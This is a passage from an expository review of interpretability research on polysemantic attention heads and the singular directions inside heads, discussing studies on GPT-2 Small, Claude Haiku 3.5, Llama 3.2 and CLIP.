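A small calculation shows how much freedom the model has. Suppose that, to update process P, the layer must add the previous token's information with weight 0.6 and that of the token before it with weight 0.2. For process Q the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Head 1 has attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on these two tokens, and head 2 has 0.5 and 0.5. The OV matrices can then give the heads these strengths in the two subspaces:

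- for P, 0.5 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.6, 0.2);
- for Q, 0.5 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.7, 0.3).

Both updates are exact, though both heads contribute to both processes and neither head's attention map matches the pattern either process requires. Another pair of heads, each attending to only one of the tokens, could produce the same totals. The study's measure, effective subspace attention, combines attention patterns with the OV matrices to recover what the heads jointly do in a given subspace, even when the individual attention maps are uninterpretable.

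Because the subspaces are perpendicular, we could remove head 2's contribution to P without affecting Q. The model would still update P, but incorrectly, because P's weights would change from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.05).

### Why a layer needs many heads

If functions can be spread so freely, it is not obvious why a layer should have many heads instead of one large one. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) answers this by counting how many relations a layer's query and key matrices can store. A relation is a pair of items in which the first should attend to the second. In the simplest case, each of m items has exactly one target, so no item needs to attend to several others at once.

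The items' vectors have length d_model, which is smaller than m, so they overlap, and every relation that a head stores adds noise to the others. In Adler's construction, a head of internal dimension d_k that serves B items produces a signal proportional to d_k and noise of roughly

(B / d_model) · √(d_k log m).

For the signal to exceed the noise, d_k must grow in proportion to (B / d_model)² log m. A single head serving all m items needs a dimension of about (m / d_model)² log m. If we use m / d_model heads with d_model items each, every head needs a dimension of only about log m, and the total is (m / d_model) log m. With 512 items and vectors of length 32, splitting the work reduces the total by a factor of about 16, ignoring constants. Adler proves this advantage only for this way of building a head and notes that the proof doesn't rule out better single-head designs.

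Experiments agree well with the theory. In small trained models, the lowest total dimension that worked was about 1.19 · m log m / d_model. Adler also trained a full transformer layer on a retrieval task with 6,144 common tokens and GPT-2's 768-dimensional embeddings. The theory suggests about 6,144 / 768 = 8 heads for this task, and four to eight typically did best. At the larger total dimensions, a single head either failed completely or stalled at around 81 per cent accuracy, while several heads with the same total dimension came close to perfect accuracy.

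If the argument is right, heads should be polysemantic. Each relation belongs to one head, but each head holds about d_model relations, which in the construction share nothing except their assignment to that head. On this account, a layer has many heads because that reduces noise, which is no reason to expect one function per head. Trained language models may still group related relations in the same head. Adler's relations are random, so there were no related ones to group.

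### What toy models leave open

Toy models show that heads can share functions and that ordinary training sometimes produces this sharing, but they don't show how common it is in large trained models. Anthropic chose OV-incoherent rules because they force heads to share, and nobody knows what proportion of the useful patterns in English are OV-incoherent.

Larger models also have alternatives that one-layer toys lack. An early head could record at the token 1 that a 0 came before it, and a neuron in the same layer could respond to this combination and raise the logit of 4, so no second head would have to cancel anything. A rule that must be spread over heads in a toy model therefore might not be spread over heads in GPT-2.

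We also can't learn from toy models how many functions a head can hold. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) notes that a single head followed by a neural network can approximate essentially any function if its dimension or numerical precision is high enough. The limits in toy models therefore depend on the sizes the experimenters chose and on what they put after the heads.

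Finally, the functions that the network uses may not match the experimenter's list of rules, as the skip-trigram model showed. If the right description was hard to find there, where every rule was known, it will be harder to find in a model whose rules we have to guess.

### Evidence from language models

The most direct attempt to find attention superposition in a real model is in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a network with 100,000 learned features to reproduce what an attention layer does in an 18-layer language model. Each feature moved information between tokens using its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. They then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head.

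The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, though in their summary they write of "significant evidence". They also ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper.

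The result is good evidence that heads share functions, but weaker evidence of superposition in the strict sense. Suppose a layer has three induction heads that do the same thing. The first version can describe them with one feature, while the second needs three, although the model has no more functions than heads and each head could perform the function alone. Many of the features found were induction features that relied mainly on known induction heads.

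The same applies to their evidence that functions extend over several layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. But they chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there, so these two layers may overlap more than others do.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the weights. It splits a language model's query and key matrices into components, ignoring the boundaries between heads, and most components have some weight in every head. The paper calls this only weak evidence of computation across heads, because a component's weights in a given head may hardly affect what the model does.

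There is also evidence that one head can serve several functions. Jermyn and colleagues often found several induction features with nearly identical combinations of heads. These features share their routing, so they must differ in the information they move. Intervening on a single head therefore changes only part of such a feature and also affects the other features that use that head. For example, if several induction heads copy both surnames and code, scaling one of them to strengthen surname copying leaves the other heads' contributions unchanged and also strengthens code copying.

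## What heads do on ordinary text

To learn what the heads in a trained language model do, we have to observe them on real text. Researchers often choose text that suits one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and then label the heads that matter for it. This is a sensible way to explain the task, but it may not reveal a head's other functions. Finding those requires running the model on a broad sample of text and examining the head wherever it is active.

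### Early examples

Kadem and Zheng illustrate polysemanticity with head 1.4 (head 4 in layer 1) of a four-layer, attention-only transformer trained on web text and code. In 2023, investigators ran the model on 5,000 prompts from its training data and collected about 5 million rows of attention weights from this head. Each row holds the weights from one position to the positions it can attend to. The investigators assigned a row to a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of the row.

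Head 1.4 most often attended to the few tokens just before the current one. In many other rows it attended only to the markers at the start and end of the text, which the investigators counted as inactivity. Sometimes it acted as an induction head. Many rows fitted no category, including about 87 per cent of the rows for two tokens that represent a line break followed by spaces. The investigators believe that in most of these the head attended to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

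To test whether the model depended on these patterns, they wrote prompts that each brought out one pattern. At the relevant position, they then forced the head to attend only to the start marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first: normal → forced | Mean probability of right token: normal → forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
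| Previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect.

So one head matters for at least three kinds of prediction. It is less clear what information the head moves, because the researchers changed only its attention pattern and made little progress on how it implements the behaviours. The head may copy the same kind of information in all three cases, but scaling it would probably still change all three kinds of prediction.

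Other heads produce clearly different kinds of output. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that map a token to the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". They passed each token's embedding through the first layer of neurons and then through a head's OV matrix, and checked whether the correct next token got the highest logit in its category. For "Monday", "Tuesday" had to get a higher logit than any other day. They called a head a successor head if its output was correct for more than half of the tokens tested, and found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

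This test can detect only succession, so they also tested L12H0, the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, on 128 random passages of 512 tokens from The Pile, a large text collection. At each position they measured how much the head's direct effect improved the prediction of the next token. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the total improvement, and cases that fitted no category for 28.7 per cent. The remaining third came from completing acronyms, copying an earlier token, and "greater-than" predictions, where the next token comes later in a sequence than the attended token but not immediately after it.

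The greater-than behaviour may not be a separate function. The head's OV matrix generally favours later members of a sequence over earlier ones, so a prediction such as "third" after "first" could be a by-product of counting. Acronyms are harder to explain this way. For example, the head helps predict "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (". Gould and colleagues point out that counting and acronym prediction can also apply to the same text, since "the First Limited Corporation," could lead to either "Second" or "FLC". Someone who amplified the head to make the model count more reliably might therefore get unwanted abbreviations.

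### Three behaviours in one head

The clearest recent example comes from Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model that Luger and colleagues examined with their HeadVis tool. Earlier work had described a head in one of its early layers that computes the width of the current line of text. When Luger and colleagues looked at the text on which the head was most active, they found it attending in three situations:

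- from a line break to a previous line break, which is the behaviour already known;
- from the second part of a year to the first, because the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776";
- from a later part of a long word to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret".

These accounted for most of the examples they saw.

Tokens that look different to a person can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the head might still have been doing the same thing in all three situations. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs where its output was largest. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets of vectors, line breaks, years and split words formed separate clusters along the first few directions.

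Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because directions with high variance need not affect the attention score, and behaviours that overlap in the first few directions may separate in others. Here, though, the clusters agree with the attention maps. The clusters in the output vectors matter most for side effects, because they suggest that the head writes something different in each situation. Editing one of these directions might then spare the other behaviours, which scaling the whole head can't do. However, they have not determined whether the behaviours are in superposition, so such an edit may not be possible.

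The head's three behaviors could arguably be counted as two. Split years and split words both involve attending from a later piece to an earlier one, so both could be described as "joining what the tokenizer has split". Line breaks don't fit that description, so the head looks polysemantic either way.

When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. An experimenter who tested an edit on the year 1990 could therefore wrongly conclude that it had no effect on years. The attention maps had not revealed this limit, and neither had HeadVis, which can split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. On single examples, these contributions linked "1" to the three-digit ending, as expected from a head that handles every year from 1000 to 1999.

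Luger and colleagues found this head without much searching and expect to find more like it. But they picked it because its behaviours separated so cleanly. This one head is good evidence that such heads exist in commercial models, but not of how common they are.

### Heads that are harder to classify

Researchers first noticed another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 because it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. On broad data, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was also active, for example, on a function that classifies sentiment and on a dialogue between two speakers. The features differ from case to case, and the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurs with the key feature for sentiment. This answer-selection head therefore looks at first like a better example of polysemanticity than the line-width head.

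Three observations count against this. Principal component analysis gave one continuous cloud with no clusters. In every case examined, the OV matrix copied whatever content was stored at the attended token. Finally, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked some content as relevant, in contexts other than multiple-choice questions. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, all the closest features were about years.

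Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one function, helping the model repeat something from the context by identifying what the model is about to mention. They base this on a handful of examples and have no description of the function precise enough to test.

Even if they are right, doubling the head's output to strengthen the model's multiple-choice answers would also double what the head copies in dialogues and sentiment labels. Editing the head's keys would probably not separate these cases well, because the key matrix has already mapped their features to similar directions.

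A third head shows that even a very successful experiment can explain only part of what a head does. This head attends mostly between places, people and teams, and it can favour pairs that don't belong together. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20 per cent expected if it had no preference.

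This behaviour comes from the head's weights. In the residual stream, a country's vector has an average cosine of +0.17 with the vectors of its own cities. The head's query and key matrices reverse the sign, so the country's query has an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of those cities. For cities in other countries, the average is close to zero. The country therefore attends less to its own cities than to cities in other countries, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression.

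The pattern is much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's examples have nothing to do with places, and in others all the places are from the same region. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. So the example did fit the rule, though this couldn't be seen from the tokens. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does with places and don't claim to know the rest.

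Luger and colleagues suspect that a good way of dividing attention into units would split the line-width head into three units but keep the answer-selection head as one unit that needs many dimensions. Nobody has shown this for either head. The line-width head seems the natural place to try their proposed test, in which several single-purpose heads must together reproduce the original. Even if the test succeeded, other heads might also contribute to the same three behaviours. Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several heads in this way, but they have no confirmed example from a real language model.

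### A single role that explains most of a head

The description of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppression head discussed earlier, is precise enough to test on all kinds of text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and suppresses that prediction, which makes "war" more likely.

*Copy Suppression* first looks at the completions on which the head has the largest effect. The top 5 per cent account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80 per cent of a sample from these, the suppressed token met three conditions:

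- it was among the model's ten likeliest predictions before the head acted;
- it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most;
- it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The head's weights are consistent with this. The OV matrix should suppress whichever token the head attends to, and for 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary that token is among the ten it suppresses most. The QK matrix should make the head attend to whatever token the model is predicting. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the predicted token's own earlier occurrence gets a higher score than any other token.

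The best evidence comes from an experiment that removes everything else the head does. At each position, it keeps what the head copies from the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly there, and replaces the rest with an average. Of what remains, it keeps only the part that lowers the source token's own logit. Let D_kept be the average change in the model's predictions after this edit, and D_removed the average change when the head's whole direct effect gives way to its mean. (The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.) The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

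1 − D_kept / D_removed = 76.9 per cent.

Keeping only the predicted source tokens, without restricting what the head writes, preserves 95.2 per cent of the effect. Restricting only what the head writes preserves 81.1 per cent, so most of the unexplained part seems to lie there. It could come from a second function or from small departures from ideal copy suppression. Copy suppression explains 88.1 per cent of the effect in the 1 per cent of completions where removing the head changes the predictions most, so any second function probably matters mainly where removing the head changes them little.

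The description of the main role is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify exactly when the head acts or how strongly. But it is hard to think of another head for which someone has made such a specific claim and then measured how much it leaves out.

Intervening on other heads can also change what head 10.7 does. If an experimenter removes the heads that copy a name, the model predicts that name less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. In a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, head 10.7 and a similar head in the next layer account for 39 per cent of the model's compensation for the removal.

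### Counting the heads of GPT-2 Small

To estimate what share of heads is polysemantic, one has to look at all the heads of a model. Kissane and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small, using a sparse autoencoder for each attention layer. If dᵢ,ₖ is head k's slice of the feature direction dᵢ, then that head's share in the feature is

‖dᵢ,ₖ‖ / (‖dᵢ,₁‖ + ‖dᵢ,₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢ,₁₂‖),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a slice. Suppose one slice has length 0.98 and the other eleven have length 0.06 each. The share of the main head is 0.98 / 1.64, or about 0.60, although its slice makes up 96 per cent of the squared length of the feature. A share of 0.6 can thus mean that a feature belongs almost entirely to one head.

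The measure seems to work reasonably well. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features in which a known induction head had a share of at least 0.6. Of these, 450 passed a test for induction, meaning they usually activated where a token was about to repeat and not where it first appeared. Of 500 features in which the head's share was below 0.1, only three passed.

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, they then took the ten features in which the head had the largest share. One annotator inspected all of them, looking at the text that activates each feature, the earlier tokens it draws on and the predictions it makes more likely. The annotator judged whether each head's ten features had something in common.

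| Label | The ten features | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibly monosemantic | All related | 14 |
| Plausibly monosemantic, minor exception | All but one or two related | 8 |
| Plausibly bisemantic | Two clear groups | 4 |
| Polysemantic | Everything else | 118 |

The paper gives two figures for the share of heads that are polysemantic, "over 90%" and 81.9 per cent, both from this table. The first counts every head except the 14 monosemantic candidates, or 130 of 144. The second counts only the 118 heads in the last row. The four heads with two groups of features clearly have at least two functions, but the eight with minor exceptions are harder to classify. Without those eight, 122 of 144 heads, or about 85 per cent, have at least two functions. An experimenter who wants to avoid side effects should probably treat the eight as polysemantic too, since scaling a head could change an unrelated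 feature even if only one in ten of its features is unrelated.

In the first four layers, the features mostly responded to single tokens or pairs of tokens. In the middle layers they responded to more complex things, such as phrases that give reasons or describe distances in time. In the last layer they were mostly about grammar again. The candidates for monosemantic heads included a head that attends to the previous token, several induction heads, and a head that copies prepositions.

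### How reliable the count is

Sparse autoencoders learn some features that nobody can interpret, and these could make a monosemantic head look polysemantic. In random samples from GPT-2 Small, about 80 per cent of the features were interpretable. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every head had one function, but each of its ten features independently had a 20 per cent chance of looking unrelated to it. All ten would then look related in about 11 per cent of the heads, or 15 heads, which is close to the 14 that Kissane and colleagues found. But about 82 heads would have one or two exceptions, and they found only eight. Uninterpretable features alone can't explain the result, though they may have somewhat raised the number of heads that looked polysemantic.

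Deciding what counts as related is a more serious problem. Head 9.0 is classed as a monosemantic candidate because it tracks specific concepts, including what is happening to time, where the focus should be, and actions done to eyes. Head 5.10, the context head discussed earlier, is classed as polysemantic, though it is hard to see why time and eyes belong together more than head 5.10's contexts do. An annotator who consistently preferred broad descriptions might have found far fewer polysemantic heads.

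The method probably also misses some functions. Ten features for each of twelve heads is 120 per layer, about half a per cent of a dictionary with 24,576 directions, and two of the layers have dictionaries twice that size. Ten features may cover little of what a head does, since the induction head in the two-layer model had hundreds of features for predicting different tokens. The ranking also favours features that one head writes almost alone. In the same two-layer model, a feature for questions that start with "Which" depended substantially on three heads. Such a feature could rank low for all of its heads, so the count is most likely to miss functions that heads share.

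For these reasons Kissane and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. It would be one if every judgement of "unrelated" were correct, because one unrelated feature shows that a head isn't monosemantic, while ten related ones are only weak evidence that it is. But they also say they may have overlooked monosemantic heads whose common pattern wasn't visible in a small sample of features. The figure could therefore be too high or too low, so "estimate" seems a better word.

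They ablated one polysemantic head, which is involved in both copying digits and completing web addresses. On synthetic prompts for each task, removing it did more damage than removing any other head in its layer. This supports calling that head polysemantic, and similar checks on the other 129 would make the count much more convincing.

Kissane and colleagues also checked two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it looks for longer repetitions than head 5.5, with at least two matching tokens instead of one. On real examples of such repetitions, head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next was 0.55. When the researchers changed one of the matching tokens, it fell to 0.05, while for head 5.5 it was still 0.43. The features can therefore reveal real differences between heads that share a label. However, they pointed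 to only two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6.

The count is fairly good evidence that most heads in GPT-2 Small write several kinds of feature that a person would not naturally group together. The exact figure of 90 per cent is much less certain.

### Larger models

GPT-2 Small has only about 100 million parameters, so its heads may not be typical. Kadem and Zheng write that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale, because larger models put more functions into each head. That is possible, but larger models also have more heads, so they could have more functions without having more per head. Testing the claim would require applying the same standard for polysemanticity to models of several sizes.

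Surveying heads with sparse autoencoders may be harder in larger models. Kissane and colleagues trained one on a single layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and found that 66 per cent of the 30 features they sampled were interpretable. An average of 90 features were active at once, compared with at most 21 in any layer of GPT-2 Small, so an annotator would have more doubtful features to judge. Repeating the survey by looking at attention patterns should be easier, because Luger and colleagues have published a HeadVis demo that covers every head of the newer Gemma 3 1B.

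In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used only the weights of six language models to measure how strongly their heads implement each of 20 operations. They found heads for some of these operations that earlier studies had overlooked. They also built an automatic pipeline that describes a head's most salient operations, and human judges found the descriptions plausible for most heads. This is compatible with a high rate of polysemanticity, because a plausible description of a head's main operations can leave out its other functions.

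*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects to naming heads after tasks, partly because heads are polysemantic. It uses automatic interpretation to label a head's singular directions instead, so one head can have several labels. Several labels don't necessarily mean several functions, because a head with a single function can also have many singular directions.

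## Whether singular directions inside a head carry separate concepts

Singular directions are useful for control only if the model represents different concepts along different directions. We can test this by checking whether a behaviour depends on only a few of a trained head's singular directions, and whether unrelated behaviours depend on different ones.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in *Talking Heads* (2024) that heads in different layers of a language model communicate through a few singular directions. One head writes into a small subspace of the residual stream, and a later head reads from it. This was early evidence that singular directions matter, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that it concerns communication between heads and mostly leaves open whether one head keeps several functions separate.

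### Removing most directions in GPT-2 Small

Ahmad and colleagues decomposed the matrices of every head and every layer of neurons in GPT-2 Small and gave each singular direction a mask mₖ between 0 and 1. With the masks in place, a head writes the sum over k of

σₖ [(mₖ z + (1 − mₖ) z′)·uₖ] vₖ.

Here z is the attention-weighted average of the source vectors on the current prompt, and z′ comes from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly and has a different right answer. The direction works normally at mₖ = 1, while at mₖ = 0 it still writes an output, but one that depends on the corrupted prompt. Like mean ablation, this is less disruptive than setting the direction to zero.

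The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_masked) + λ (m₁ + m₂ + …).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal predictions and the masked ones. The second is a penalty for each direction kept, so a direction should be kept only if the predictions depend on it. Ahmad and colleagues trained separate masks for three tasks and counted a direction as removed if its final mask value was 0.01 or less.

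| Task | Example | Directions removed | Accuracy: full → masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | 91.3% | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gender pronoun | "So David is a really great friend, isn't" → "he" | 96.8% | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Greater-than | "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" → "28" | 95.2% | not reported | 0.33 |

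Ahmad and colleagues write that removing over 95 per cent of the directions has minimal impact on the last two tasks. That is a fair description for pronouns but not obviously for greater-than, where exact match is only a third. Exact match seems to be the share of prompts on which the full and masked models make the same prediction. A different prediction may still be correct, since many years come after 1314, but we can't tell whether it is without an accuracy figure.

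They also report that the learned masks reproduce the model better than keeping the largest singular values or a random selection, but none of the paper's tables include numbers for this comparison.

Even a perfect result would show only that a narrow task needs few directions. That could be true of a head with a single function, and those directions could also carry other concepts. Comparing one head's masks on unrelated tasks would be more informative. Little overlap between them would be good evidence that the head uses separate directions for its different functions.

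### What the directions of one head do

Earlier studies had identified head 9.6 as a "name mover", which attends to names earlier in the sentence and copies them. Ahmad and colleagues looked at its QK matrix. Singular direction k contributes

σₖ (xᵢ·uₖ)(vₖ·xⱼ)

to the score between tokens i and j, so one can see which tokens each direction favours. They describe three directions:

| Direction | What it favours | Mask |
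|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first token of the text | 0.53 |
| 7 | Names over actions | 0.64 |
| 28 | Names, especially when first mentioned | 0.97 |

Direction 7 adds 3.52 on average to the score of a name and subtracts 4.44 from the score of a verb such as "went" or "gave". Direction 28 adds 5.22 for "Kevin" at its first mention, 2.07 at its second, and 0.50 for "the". The label "salience of names" is only approximate because "and" gets between 2.92 and 3.85, more than some repeated names get.

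Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations, but the three directions could easily serve one function. Although they respond to different things, all three belong to the QK matrix and so affect only where the head attends. A head that copies names has to find them first, and attending to the first token may just be how it stays inactive when there is no name to copy. If so, removing direction 7 would make the head worse at finding names rather than remove one concept and leave another intact.

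Direction 7 also shows that a singular direction has two ends. Reversing the signs of both uₖ and vₖ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the choice of which end is positive is arbitrary. In direction 7, names are at one end and actions at the other, and changing σ₇ affects both. Two unrelated concepts could share a singular direction in the same way.

A function can also be spread over several directions. In the greater-than task, Ahmad and colleagues list six directions of head 9.1's QK matrix that each give their highest score to the two-digit ending of the year on 73 to 100 per cent of prompts. One that does so on 91 per cent has a mask close to zero, presumably because the others make it redundant.

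Some of the labels rest on weak evidence. In head 10.0, one direction favours the correct name on 54 to 59 per cent of indirect-object prompts, where choosing between the two names at random would give 50 per cent. The paper treats this as a partial bias towards the right answer.

### Directions that write pronouns

What a head writes matters more for side effects. Ahmad and colleagues examined how an OV direction affects the predictions by multiplying vₖ by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits and listing the tokens whose logits rise most.

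One of the two strongest OV directions of head 9.7 promotes "their" and "they", and the other promotes "his", "he" and "himself". The head therefore writes two pronouns along perpendicular directions.

The directions are less separate in how they respond to the input. The "they" direction has an average coefficient z·u₁ of −0.33 on prompts about men and −0.17 on prompts about women, with standard deviations of about 0.03. It always pushes against "they", but about twice as strongly when the subject is a man. So it also responds to gender, and changing its strength would affect "they" by different amounts for men and women.

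In head 10.9, the two strongest directions both write "she" and "her", so editing one would leave part of the concept in place. The strongest direction of head 11.7 also writes feminine pronouns, and its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of any other direction in the paper's list. But its coefficient is nearly the same for men (0.755) and women (0.774), so it can't help the model predict whether "he" or "she" comes next, and its mask is almost zero. Scaling the whole head would amplify this constant bias towards "she".

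Ahmad and colleagues also flipped the model's choice of pronoun by editing directions like these. This result supports the labels, but because pronouns are closely related concepts, it doesn't show whether a head represents unrelated concepts in separate directions.

### Labelling directions from weights alone

CLIP is convenient for finding out what a direction means because it represents pictures and text in one space. Gentile and colleagues used this shared space in SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), a method that needs no pictures or training. They applied it to the last four layers of the image encoder in an open version of CLIP.

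One could label a direction with the words closest to it, but that often misses part of the meaning. If a direction stands for a red apple and the dictionary has no entry for that, the closest entry may be just "apple" or just "red". SITH therefore describes each written direction vₖ as a sum of several concepts. It multiplies vₖ by CLIP's final projection matrix, which brings it into the shared space, corrects for a systematic offset between pictures and text, and then proceeds as follows:

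1. Choose the concept whose text vector is most similar to vₖ. The candidates come from ConceptNet, a large public collection of everyday concepts.
2. Find the weights, none of them negative, that bring the weighted sum of the chosen concepts as close as possible to vₖ. The difference that remains is the residual r.
3. Give each remaining concept g the score r·g + λ · (average similarity of g to the concepts already chosen), and add the one with the highest score.
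4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K concepts.

With λ = 0, this is a standard algorithm called non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit. The added term raises the scores of concepts similar to those already chosen. Suppose SITH has already chosen "pink red". "Scarlet" has an r·g of 0.30 and a similarity to "pink red" of 0.8, while "telephone" has an r·g of 0.40 and a similarity of 0.1. The standard algorithm would choose "telephone" because its r·g is higher. With λ = 0.3, "scarlet" scores 0.54 and "telephone" 0.43, so SITH chooses "scarlet".

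With five concepts per direction, the results are often easy to recognise:

- In layer 23, the strongest direction of head 8 gets "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".
- In layer 22, the strongest direction of head 7 gets "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".
- In layer 21, a direction of head 11 gets "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "sandiego".
- In layer 20, the strongest direction of head 4 gets "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

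The last list is hard to explain unless the direction stands for pairs of things. But each of these examples comes from a different head, so they don't show that one head carries unrelated concepts. A head could have separate directions for red and green and still deal only with colour.

### How good the labels are

Gentile and colleagues measured fidelity by the cosine between a direction and the sum of concepts that describes it. A language model rated the coherence of each list of concepts from 1 to 5, where a list like "vintage toaster" and "hiking" should get a 1. Taking the concepts closest to the direction gave very coherent lists but poor fidelity, even with 50 concepts. The standard algorithm had good fidelity but less coherent lists. SITH kept most of the coherence of the first method and most of the fidelity of the second.

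The coherence score partly reflects the method, because SITH favors similar concepts. But fidelity would be lower if this made the lists badly wrong. No method reproduced all the directions perfectly. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some directions also contain information that has no name or doesn't matter for the task.

CLIP classified pictures almost as accurately on four datasets after all the singular vectors of its last layer were replaced with their descriptions. A vision-language model also rated whether each direction's description matched the pictures most similar to that direction in a collection of about 12 million. The ratings were high in all four layers and highest in the last.

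These tests show that the labels describe the singular directions well, but not that these are the right directions to label. If SITH can describe almost any vector as a sum of concepts, it could also describe randomly rotated directions, and replacing those with their descriptions would do equally little harm. To show that the singular directions are special, one would have to run SITH on rotated directions and get clearly worse lists of concepts.

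Gentile and colleagues also used the labels to remove or strengthen particular concepts in CLIP. Such edits are a better test of whether the directions are separate.

### Holidays and places in one head

The best example of unrelated concepts in one head comes from Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. Cho and colleagues labelled the three strongest singular directions of each matrix in every head by having a language model describe the text that activates each direction. They then measured how well each description predicted which other texts would activate the direction, using an F1 score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.143 for random ones.

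Head 25 in layer 11 has these labels, among others:

| Part of the head | Label | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QK, first direction, attending token | "From" followed by a place | 0.85 |
| QK, first direction, attended token | "Inc", file extensions, and abbreviations such as NY and TX | 0.67 |
| QK, second direction, attending token | Festivals, particularly Christmas | 0.96 |
| QK, second direction, attended token | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
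| OV, first direction, reading side | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
| OV, second direction, reading side | Pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |

In one text, the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and Cho and colleagues think it copies information that marks the pumpkin as a Halloween pumpkin rather than an ordinary vegetable. When they set the second singular value of the QK matrix to zero, this attention weakened, as expected from the label.

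Holidays and places are largely unrelated, so this head looks polysemantic, with its concepts on separate directions. A full test would also have to show that attention between places stays the same when the holiday direction is zeroed. The separation applies only to where the head attends. Both OV labels are about holidays, so we don't know how the head handles information about places once it attends to them. Zeroing the holiday direction changed the head's attention, but this doesn't show that it changed the model's predictions.

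As Cho and colleagues acknowledge, the high F1 scores are not good evidence on their own, because earlier work had found plausible explanations even for random directions. Many singular directions also scored zero, perhaps because they respond to something more abstract than particular words. Cho and colleagues add that a singular direction need not be monosemantic and that one feature may be spread over several directions.

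### Why singular directions might match features

The definition of singular value decomposition doesn't involve concepts, so it is surprising that singular directions are so often interpretable. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) offers an explanation of why this happens in the QK matrix.

Suppose a head should attend from token i to token j when token i contains feature x₁ and token j contains feature y₁. Each token is a sum of features, most of them irrelevant to this head. The attention score should be high for x₁ with y₁ and low for every other combination. The easiest way to do this is to devote one singular direction to the pair.

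Their first theorem makes this precise. Let C be the sum of xᵢᵀxᵢ over all the features that can occur in the attending token, and let D be the same sum for the attended token. The trained QK matrix then has only one non-zero singular value, and its directions are

u₁ ∝ x₁C⁻¹ and v₁ ∝ y₁D⁻¹.

Multiplying by C⁻¹ corrects for overlap with the other features. In the isotropic case, where the features cover all directions evenly, C is a multiple of the identity matrix. The correction then leaves the direction unchanged, and the singular direction is exactly the feature.

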